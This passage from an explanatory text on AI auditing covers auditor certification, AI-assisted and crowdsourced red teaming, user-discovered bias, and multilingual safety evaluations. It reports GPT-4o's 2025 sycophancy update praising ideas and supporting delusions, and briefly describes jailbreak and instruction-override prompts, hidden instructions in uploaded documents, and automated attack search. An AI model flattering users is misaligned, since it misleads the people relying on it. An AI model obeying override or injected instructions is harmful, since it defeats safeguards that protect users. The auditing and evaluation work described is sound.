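A hospital that cannot test its own chatbot will also struggle to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Certification is meant to help with this, and the closest thing to an international standard for AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published it in July 2025 with the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology. It sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. According to IEC (2025), meeting the requirements helps certifiers demonstrate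 "competence, consistency and reliability".

The standard adds to older, general rules for certifiers of management systems. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, says the additions address AI-specific difficulties in areas such as ethics and data quality. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a page from the British standards body, calls certifying AI management systems a new market and mentions specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff.

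However, a management system consists of an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures. A certifier could confirm that the hospital has a sound procedure for testing its chatbot without reading any of the chatbot's answers in Spanish. The certificate would be some evidence that the hospital takes testing seriously, but weak evidence that the answers are safe.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that auditors should have standardised training and accreditation and follow a professional code, as financial auditors do. They point out that laws on AI audits mostly address independence and offer little guidance on qualifications or procedures. Two auditors could therefore do work of very different quality under the same law, and a client might not notice. Certificate courses had started to appear by 2024. Lam and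 colleagues work with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they know the profession's problems from practice but also have a commercial interest in it.

Lam and colleagues prefer that the company run the tests and the auditor check how well it did so. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of their own work. This arrangement would change which skills the auditor needs most. The hospital's auditor would have to recognise that the hospital's 900 questions were 30 questions reworded, but would not have to write 900 questions in Spanish. Lam and colleagues accept that having the auditor test the system directly may give better protection against rubber-stamping.

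Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI developers, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. They don't expect every auditing organisation to have all the skills an audit needs, and suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors. The "auditor of auditors" they propose would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits are.

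Checking finished audits may be more useful than examining auditors beforehand. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed published hiring audits and found potential problems that the city's own department had missed. Checking the auditors' credentials would not have revealed these problems. But each new layer of auditing moves the need for trust up to the next layer. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls this a "regress of mistrust". Publishing the evidence helps limit the problem because anyone with the skill can then repeat the check.

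### Whom credentials could exclude

A rule that only accredited people may audit could have stopped Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, and many testers in the early housing audits, or at least kept their work from being called an audit. Lam and colleagues' framework would not call their work an audit, because it requires both accredited auditors and formal access to the system. They acknowledge that outsiders without such access can still expose serious flaws.

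Requiring a credential also burdens some people more than others. A consultant can recover the cost of a course from clients, but a Spanish-speaking patient who could contribute ten good questions to the hospital's audit has no reason to sit an exam first. The exam would probably not test what makes those questions good. A licence also doesn't guarantee honest work, since licensed accountants signed off the accounts in the corporate scandals of the early 2000s.

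These objections are strongest against rules that apply to everyone who takes part in an audit. The hospital has good reason to want proof of competence from whoever calculates the error rates and signs the conclusion, because readers can't easily spot a mistake there. It has much less reason to want proof from someone who reports a dangerous answer, because a clinician can judge the answer directly. California's new register of AI auditors will test whether a law can make this distinction.

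### Whether AI tools can supply missing skills

If trained auditors are scarce, AI might do some of their work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tried this with 71 students from one course at an American university, most of whom had never tested an AI system in this way. The students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe recommendations or invented product details. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI tools, and about half used the tools first. The tools suggested test messages, flagged possible failures and drafted reports.

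| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate of eliciting failures | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages with results rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average hides large differences between students. Thirty had a higher success rate with the tools, six had a lower one, and the other 35 elicited no failures with or without them.

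The tools also led individual students to try a wider range of approaches, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5, but the class as a whole covered every kind of approach in both conditions. Some students said the suggestions helped when they had no ideas, but six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking.

Judgement was a bigger problem. The AI flagged a failure after 275 of the 310 messages, and students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those cases and the same severity in 81%. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One admitted that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Students did not accept everything, though, and counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successes.

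The students judged for themselves whether they had elicited a failure, and no independent expert checked their judgments. Some of the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% could come from students who counted an answer as a failure because the AI had flagged it. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the tools were available and 4.4% of the time when they were not. The students may have learned from the AI's suggestions, or the flags may have changed what they counted as a failure. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

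The tools and the shopping chatbot also ran on models from the same family, Google's Gemini 2.5, so the tools may miss mistakes they would make themselves. Newer models would probably find more failures, but people may check a better tool's work even less carefully.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. The practitioners wanted to know how current the tools' methods were and whether the suggestions had become repetitive. One said of the profession, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", meaning AI tools that look for failures by attacking a system. Managing these agents is also a skill, and probably few auditors have had much practice at it.

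The hospital could use AI to draft Spanish questions, send them to the chatbot and sort the answers. Clinicians would still need to check the sorting, preferably recording their own verdicts before seeing the AI's. They would have to read some of the answers the AI passed as well as those it flagged. If they read 300 passed answers chosen at random and found none unsafe, the hospital could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the passed answers were unsafe. Reading them would take about ten hours at two minutes an answer. The clinicians who read the Spanish answers would still have to know both medicine and Spanish.

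## Who finds unfair outputs

Clinicians who check a chatbot's Spanish answers can only judge answers to questions that somebody thought to ask. Similarly, nobody tests whether a hiring tool penalises a particular group until someone suspects it might. To find an unfair output, somebody first has to notice that it is wrong for a group, which depends largely on what that person knows and has lived through. Then somebody has to prove that it is part of a pattern, which takes fair comparisons and often hundreds or thousands of cases.

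### The chance that someone notices

Suppose several auditors examine the same system, and auditor $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of noticing a particular problem. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

This is the formula used earlier for outsiders searching with ordinary accounts, except that some auditors can now have a better chance than others. Take an invented problem that people in the affected group notice 20% of the time and everyone else notices 1% of the time. A team of twenty would do as follows:

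| Affected people on the team | Calculation | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1-0.99^{20}$ | 18% |
| One | $1-0.8\times 0.99^{19}$ | 34% |
| Ten | $1-0.8^{10}\times 0.99^{10}$ | 90% |

Replacing one of the twenty with an affected person nearly doubles the chance. The team would need to add about 21 unaffected people to get the same improvement.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that affected people notice the problem 20% of the time. If they noticed it only 2% of the time, a team with ten of them would succeed 26% of the time instead of 90%. The result also depends on people noticing problems independently, and ten people with the same background may overlook the same things. In the extreme case where either all ten notice the problem or all ten miss it, the team's chance of success falls to 28%. Dependence can also help, because one person's discovery may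 prompt others to look in the same place.

The formula counts only real problems. People also complain about outputs that turn out to be fair, and a larger team will bring in more of those complaints too.

### Users who noticed first

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 cases in which people came across harmful behaviour while using a product and then investigated or publicised it. In one, a computer engineer saw that Google Translate turned a Persian message of condolence into congratulations when it was addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for more countries. People who couldn't read Persian had no chance of noticing the error, however many of them used the product.

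Specialists can miss problems even when they search hard. Shen and colleagues cite a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". The team had apparently not considered religious bias.

These cases show that users can find what specialists overlook, but not how often they do. The researchers began with famous cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more, so they were unlikely to find complaints that nobody repeated. The people involved were also less ordinary than "everyday" suggests, since researchers, programmers or others who worked in technology started the audit in nine of the 15 cases. Latanya Sweeney and Joy Buolamwini, for example, each noticed a problem as a user and had the training to prove it.

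### What one person cannot see

Some outputs are plainly wrong on their own. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", he could tell from that one result that something was wrong. But a rejection from a hiring tool doesn't by itself show that the tool is unfair, because fair tools reject people too.

Suppose again that a tool selects 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. A rejected applicant from group B learns almost nothing about the gap, since the tool also rejects 40% of group A. Comparing results with a friend from group A adds little. The chance that the tool selects the friend and rejects the applicant is $0.60 \times 0.55$, or 33%. With a fair tool that selected half of each group, the chance would be 25%, so this result is only about 1.3 times as likely with the unfair tool.

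The gap exists only in the records of many applicants, so even a perceptive applicant cannot see it.

Small businesses on the review site Yelp ran into this difficulty. Many owners suspected that Yelp's software hid their positive reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums, where other users suggested innocent explanations, such as the software distrusting reviewers with no profile picture and few friends. Each owner could see reviews disappear from one page, but the accusation was about a difference between businesses that advertised and those that did not. The owners never proved that difference, and the lawsuits that followed failed.

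The problem with Booking.com's scores was easier to prove. A guest who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone leaving a review could repeat the test, and a researcher later confirmed the problem in a formal audit. Although this complaint was better proven than the one about Yelp, it attracted far less publicity. The site still eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

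### Giving users something to compare

With a chatbot or an image generator, one person can enter two prompts and compare the outputs. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool that makes this easier. It shows the images that Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, produces for two prompts. It also keeps a history of the user's prompts, offers examples from expert audits and shows which topics other people have covered.

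In the main trial, 45 students at an American university used the tool for 40 minutes and filed 164 reports. About three-quarters of these compared the outputs of different prompts. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until the tool showed them beside much better ones for "Indian people". Belonging to the affected group had not been enough for the student to notice the problem, but it may have been a reason to try the comparison.

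The trial had no group working without the tool, so it cannot show how much the tool helped. Students who looked at more of the expert examples found more problems per prompt. But those who looked at many examples often submitted close variations on them, so they were partly finding the same problems again.

The students' searches also overlapped. Race and gender made up 69% of the labels they used for affected groups, even though the tool highlighted neglected topics. Nobody filed a report labelled with both age and sexual orientation, or with both education and disability. Some students responded to the highlighting, including one who investigated disability because few others had. A more varied group might have investigated a wider range of topics. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Mack and others in which people with disabilities reviewed generated images and objected that most presented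 disabled people as sad, lonely and inactive wheelchair users.

### The Bias-a-Thon and the claim about experts

In autumn 2023, Penn State University held a three-week competition, the Bias-a-Thon, for prompts that make generative AI produce biased answers. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 students and staff entered 75 valid prompts.

Entrants often drew on knowledge unrelated to AI. One, who had a master's degree in religious studies, recommended that people ask about subjects they know well enough to spot a one-sided answer. Another asked ChatGPT for ten love stories, expecting few gay or lesbian couples, and found none. This second test was a small audit of several outputs together, because no single story about a man and a woman would have shown a problem.

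An entrant's screenshot shows only one answer, so the researchers converted 66 of the prompts into standard tests and ran them on nine models. They counted 53 as reproducible, but the criteria were lenient. A prompt that asked for a story or other open-ended text counted if any model gave one biased answer. A prompt that required a choice between two options counted if at least one model chose the same option more than 70% of the time. Over 20 runs, a model choosing at random would do that about 4% of the time, so a prompt tested on nine such models would have nearly a one-in-three chance of passing.

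Chance cannot explain most of the results for the choice prompts, because four of the models picked their preferred option about 85% of the time or more on average. But the score ignored which option a model preferred, so a model that always chose against the stereotype would also have passed. It is safer to say that most of the prompts produced a repeatable preference, or at least one biased answer, than to say that the results confirmed 53 biases.

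Guo and colleagues interviewed nine entrants in the competition, identified seven strategies and compared them with strategies that experts had described in earlier publications. No experts attempted the same task, and nobody measured the two groups' success rates. The competition therefore did not test the claim in a Penn State news story, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, that ordinary users' strategies worked just as well as experts' technical ones. Several of the interviewees also worked in or studied informatics or computer science, so they were not typical users.

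The news story quotes the organiser, Amulya Yadav, as saying the competition revealed "a completely fresh set of biases". The winning entry, which does sound unusual, showed that models consistently rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than a person with acne. But Guo and colleagues say that the reproducible biases still involved professions, crime and hiring, which researchers had been reporting for years. The competition is good evidence that people without training in AI auditing can find biased outputs, but weaker evidence that they find different biases from those specialists find.

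### Local knowledge in Hawai'i

In March 2025, Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on O'ahu (*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, 2026). Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian culture and language, and many teachers already use AI to plan lessons.

The teachers described errors that few outsiders would catch. One had seen ChatGPT confuse the traditional story of Maui finding the Hawaiian islands with the story of him capturing the sun. When the researchers showed a generated maths puzzle about children picking pineapples, most participants found it offensive because pineapple plantations were part of the colonisation of Hawai'i, a connection an outsider might miss. The teachers would have preferred taro, a crop that is part of their pupils' lives.

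Noticing other errors required knowledge of the schools themselves. A generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom showed only children who looked Polynesian, but one teacher guessed that about 30% of the pupils at the school were white. Knowing Hawaiian history would not have been enough to notice this.

Living or working in Hawai'i did not guarantee the relevant knowledge either. In one workshop, some participants saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, and teachers looking at an inaccurate image of an 'ohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, said they had never heard of the object. Many teachers in Hawai'i have recently moved there from the mainland. An auditor who assumed that all teachers in Hawai'i were equally likely to notice a problem would badly overestimate some of them, so it would be better to ask what each person knows.

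Some outputs also had no single correct answer to check against. Teachers explained that practitioners interpret the same proverb differently, so they would want to know who wrote a source and who taught that person. A specialist who checked the output against one published version could wrongly mark another tradition's interpretation as an error.

Zhao and colleagues opened each workshop with a presentation that covered bias in AI, then showed examples they had selected. The workshops are therefore better evidence of what teachers can recognise when asked to look for it than of what they would notice while preparing a lesson in a hurry. However, half of the participants said they had already come across bias when using AI for teaching.

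### When people miss the pattern

People can also miss a skewed pattern that is right in front of them. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar report three online experiments in which they showed 769 participants a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces, along with examples of the photographs used to train it. In some versions, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. A system trained on such pictures could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion.

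Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias in the training pictures. People usually became suspicious only when they saw the system make more mistakes with Black faces, and after that they paid little attention to the training data.

The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, particularly when all the unhappy faces were Black. This fits the noticing formula's assumption that affected people have a better chance of noticing bias, though the advantage depended on how the pictures portrayed Black people.

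Most participants in the experiments drew the right conclusion from the outputs but missed it in the training data. This suggests that access to records is of limited use to user auditors unless someone explains what to look for. The experiments included no specialists, so they do not show that trained auditors would have done better.

### When people excuse the pattern

People may not object to a disparity even when someone points it out. Alexander and colleagues gave a model invented personas and found 506 everyday decisions in which groups behaved differently. They also asked 500 American adults to compare pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and choose which one more urgently needed a review for bias. The participants made 8,010 choices but did not find any of the disparities themselves.

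People who saw the same pair of cases chose the same one 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still ranked 70 cases clearly above or below the rest, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. People gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where every member of a group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political groups, not for race or gender.

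The researchers analysed written explanations from 88 participants. Eight defended a disparity by appealing to a stereotype, for example that men are less involved with children than women are. Seven objected to a disparity because it contradicted a stereotype. When male personas called caregivers more often than female ones did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women pay more attention to children's needs. An auditor who relied on this participant would have investigated the wrong case.

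Eight out of 88 is a small share, but nobody asked participants directly about stereotypes, so others may have thought the same without writing it down. Finding a difference plausible isn't always a mistake, either. Some participants thought that non-binary people might want more privacy because they face discrimination, which is a reasonable explanation for a tendency but a much weaker one for everyone in a group behaving alike. In one case, all 20 non-binary personas made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones, and the participants ranked this case 276th out of 306.

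These results suggest that majority vote is a poor way to decide which reports deserve attention. Suppose 10% of reviewers belong to an affected group, and 80% of them recognise a harm that only 20% of the other reviewers recognise. Only 26% of all reviewers would support a report of that harm, so a majority vote would reject it.

Deng and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked 84 crowdworkers to check the students' reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found an output harmful. But in a few cases, most checkers did not understand a complaint that everyone on the research team did. The researchers suspect these reports came from people whose groups had few members among the checkers. Comments on the tool's discussion forum were more useful in such cases, because people had to give reasons for disagreeing.

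### Two complaints followed to their end

In September 2020, the researcher Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a video call with a Black colleague, whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's software automatically cropped wide pictures to the part it predicted people would look at, and it showed only Madland, who is white. Madland was not the person cropped out, but Shen and colleagues think he may have been more alert to this failure because he was already writing about a similar one.

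Madland swapped the two faces' positions, and the software still chose his. Thousands of users joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the software showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so users swapped the ties and got the same result. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

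These sensible experiments ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for that pair of photographs. They could not show how often the software favoured white faces in general, because people chose which photographs to try and the most striking results spread furthest.

Twitter's own researchers published a larger test in May 2021, using many pairs of celebrity photographs. The software favoured white people over Black people, with a 4% departure from equal treatment. The figure was 7% when they compared only women and 2% when they compared only men, so Black women fared worse than the comparison by race alone indicated. The users had been right about the direction of the bias, but it was much smaller than the viral examples suggested.

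A complaint about gender had a different result. In 2019, a user noticed that Twitter cropped the heads of two women out of a picture but kept those of two men. Few people joined in, and little happened at the time. In the 2021 test, the software favoured women over men by 8%. In a separate check for crops that focused on people's bodies, about three crops in 100 missed the head for each sex. The software did fail on the original picture, but the researchers did not find that this was typical.

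Twitter stopped automatically cropping most photographs. Later in 2021, it invited the public to continue the work users had started and search for more biases in the cropping software.

David Heinemeier Hansson's complaint about the Apple Card looked at least as convincing, because his wife got a much lower credit limit than he did even though she had a higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. But customers could not run an experiment like the one Twitter's users ran, because they could not submit the same credit application twice with only the applicant's sex changed.

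New York's Department of Financial Services could demand lending data from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department analysed nearly 400,000 applications from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records generally received similar results. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit records, for example if one of them has mostly used cards in the other's name.

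The regulator's finding applies to people with similar records, so the average limits for men and women could still differ. If women tended to have shorter credit histories, their average limit could be lower, much as the licence requirement produced a gap in the earlier hiring example.

The complaint was still useful because it prompted an investigation that only a regulator could carry out. The regulator also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which left customers unable to find out why their limits differed.

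### What makes a user's report usable

Users often sense that something is wrong before they can explain it. In an early trial for WeAudit, one person comparing pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" noticed that all the poor people wore the same style of clothes but could not say why this was a problem. A developer who received only the pictures would have to guess what the user objected to.

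AI developers and evaluators told Deng and colleagues that they needed such reports to include what the user saw, why it was harmful and to whom. On the WeAudit form, users also describe what the output would look like if the developer fixed the problem. Developers may not adopt the suggestion, but it often clarifies what the user objected to. Of the 45 students, 31 said that the form helped them express their thoughts or understand the harm.

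Developers also need enough detail to repeat the test. A useful report about the hospital chatbot discussed earlier might contain the following:

| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Exact input, date and version | The Spanish message saying that a child is "intoxicado", sent that morning through the hospital's website |
| What the user saw | Advice about alcohol |
| A comparison | The same message with "comió algo en mal estado" (ate something that had gone bad) produced advice about food poisoning |
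| Why it is harmful, and to whom | Parents who use the word in this sense could lose time while a child is ill |
| What a good answer would do | Ask what the child ate and explain when to seek urgent care |
| The user's connection to the problem | A parent whose family uses the word this way |

The comparison is the most useful part for an auditor, because it suggests a cause and is easy to repeat with other messages. The last row helps developers judge how much the user knows about the problem. In WeAudit, users check boxes to indicate whether a report concerns their own identity or people they know. One practitioner liked this because it made reports more credible without collecting detailed personal information.

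Some of the students' reports remained hard to interpret even with the form, probably because it did not ask where someone would use the image. A picture that would be harmless in a private joke might be damaging in a school textbook. To help decide what to fix first, some practitioners also wanted users to rate how serious each problem was.

A company does not have to act on a good report. Several practitioners said they would pay particular attention to reports that surprised other users, one because such reactions showed what might attract attention on social media. This would put problems that embarrass the company ahead of less surprising ones that may do more harm. Deng and colleagues also warn that a reporting system lets the developer decide whether to act, and may give users less leverage than going public, as Twitter's users did.

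Companies that pay for reports have to decide whether to pay per report or for time spent searching. The students tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and some who filed few reports wrote ones that practitioners found especially valuable. Paying per report would reward people who file many variations on a known problem. Paying for time would be fairer to those who search widely, but one practitioner worried that it would also reward people who only pretended to search.

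## Who finds robustness failures

A parent who reports the hospital chatbot's answer about an "intoxicado" child has found an input that nobody on the audit team had tried. A robustness failure stays hidden until some change in the inputs or conditions exposes it, so the people most likely to find it are those who cause or meet that change. Owotogbe and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from changes that occur naturally, such as noise or unfamiliar data. When choosing auditors, it helps to divide the natural changes further:

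| What exposes the failure | Example for the hospital chatbot | Who is best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A rare everyday input | A patient dictates a question with the television on | Large numbers of users |
| An unfamiliar language or setting | A Spanish word has a local meaning | Testers who live or work there |
| A deliberate attack | Someone hides an instruction in an uploaded document | Skilled testers with automated search |
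| A change after release | The supplier updates the model overnight | Continuous monitoring and users' reports |

Users find rare inputs because they send so many. Suppose the chatbot answers one question in 100,000 dangerously. An auditor who tests 3,000 questions has only a 3% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If patients at many hospitals ask a million questions a day, they get about ten dangerous answers every day. But the patients who get them may not realise that the answers are wrong, and they don't know about each other's cases.

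### An update that users liked at first

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) describes it uncritically praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

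OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations covered maths, coding, chat quality and personality, and its safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used the product. The results looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and released it.

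The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Users' ratings had helped cause the problem and hide it. The update used them as an extra training signal, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People whose plans the model praises have a reason to click thumbs-up, so reviewers cannot tell from a rating whether an answer was good or just flattering. They can tell from a written complaint because it describes what is wrong. However, some specialists had noticed something before users did, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of public complaints from that of its own monitoring.

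### Three faults at once

Sycophancy took only days to recognise because the update reached everyone and had one obvious symptom. Anthropic had a harder problem in early August 2025, when some users began saying that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes caused the model to exclude the most probable next word.

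Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It opened an investigation only in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from the overall success rate. Suppose the right servers complete 80% of test tasks and the wrong ones 70%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.92%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for hiring tools, an auditor would need about 3.9 million tasks from before the fault and as many from after it began to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, about 10,000 tasks from each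 period would be enough. An engineer who already suspected the wrong servers could compare the two types directly, with about 290 tasks on each.

Users' reports could have helped identify those servers, but they seemed to contradict each other. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so two people could try the same prompt repeatedly and disagree about whether Claude had got worse. The three bugs also had different symptoms and affected different models. Anthropic's privacy rules made the problem harder to diagnose by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

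### Complaints in 2026

A similar problem affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes:

| Change | What it did to the product | What Anthropic's checks had shown | Time until reversal or repair |
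|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Claude seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower quality and much shorter waits | 34 days |
| 26 March: a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | No fault, in code reviews, automated tests and staff use | 15 days |
| 16 April: an instruction to write less | Coding quality fell | No decline at first, then a 3% drop on one test in a broader set | 4 days |

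The March 4 change differed from the other two because Anthropic had measured the loss of quality and thought shorter waits were worth it. Many users disagreed. More testing would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about whether shorter waits justified lower quality.

The deletion bug was a more ordinary failure of testing. It appeared only in sessions that users had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately made the fixes possible. It later gave the faulty code to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for automated checking, though Anthropic already knew which changes to examine.

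OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger, mostly harmless case, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. While OpenAI was checking for verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen several mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's release.

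OpenAI found the first real clue months later, after GPT-5.4 came out. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. These mentions were about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The training for that personality had rewarded goblin metaphors, and the habit had spread to other responses. By the time OpenAI knew this, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

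Nobody would have written a test for the word "goblin" in advance. Once people had identified the word, OpenAI could easily count it across all of ChatGPT's traffic, which outsiders could not do.

### What local testers add

A product with few users in a language will get few complaints in it, so somebody has to go looking for failures. Government AI institutes have done this together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on their second joint exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Both models are now old, so the results are more useful for learning how to test than for judging current products.

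The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, and local staff checked the translations and judged the answers. Some of the problems they noticed would have been very hard for outsiders to see. Canada's team, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that one prompt about infringing the copyright in *The Waste Land* no longer tested misuse under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired. In Kenya, annotators noticed that the language model scoring the answers had recorded one that began "Samahani, siwezi" (sorry, I can't) as not refusing.

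On average, annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The gap was larger for prompts that tried to override the model's instructions. In Japan's own tests, such prompts worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English on one model, and 33% in Japanese and 23% in English on the other. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

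The automated scorer disagreed with annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Such percentages can make a scorer look better than it is, because most answers are acceptable and easy to agree on. The Japanese team published full counts for one set of 400 prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that annotators found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
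| Of those, answers the scorer also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Of those, answers the scorer accepted | 40 | 19 |

The scorer missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers, or 53%. Without annotators, the institutes would have put the first model's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%. The scorer never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. Across languages, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

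The annotators' judgments were also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several answers, and one reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the automated verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with those verdicts.

For the third exercise, on agents, the organisers kept those verdicts off the main annotation sheet. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Average pass rates were only about 46% and 23%. Depending on the language, one automated scorer disagreed with annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, although Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least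 disagreement in the earlier exercise. The tasks, models and annotation procedure had all changed, so a scorer's good record in a language may not carry over to a new kind of test.

Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages by safety. Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Some failures also came from the test itself. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the simulated software the agent used, the agent could fail for that reason alone.

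Some automated scorers do much better. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a scorer with native speakers who followed the same written guidelines. When the choice was only between safe and unsafe, Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison that used an older GPT-4 model as the scorer and found especially low agreement for Bengali. It makes sense to have local annotators check a sample for each language and kind of task before trusting a scorer with the rest.

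### Attackers and public contests

Local testers have the advantage of knowing which inputs matter, but an attacker can instead try a great many. If one variant in 50,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a program that tries 100,000 different variants has an 86% chance of finding one that works. Five hundred volunteers who try 200 each send just as many messages, but they have the same chance only if their messages are equally varied, and people tend to start with tricks they have heard of. However, Park and colleagues point out that automated attackers can miss harms specific to a field.

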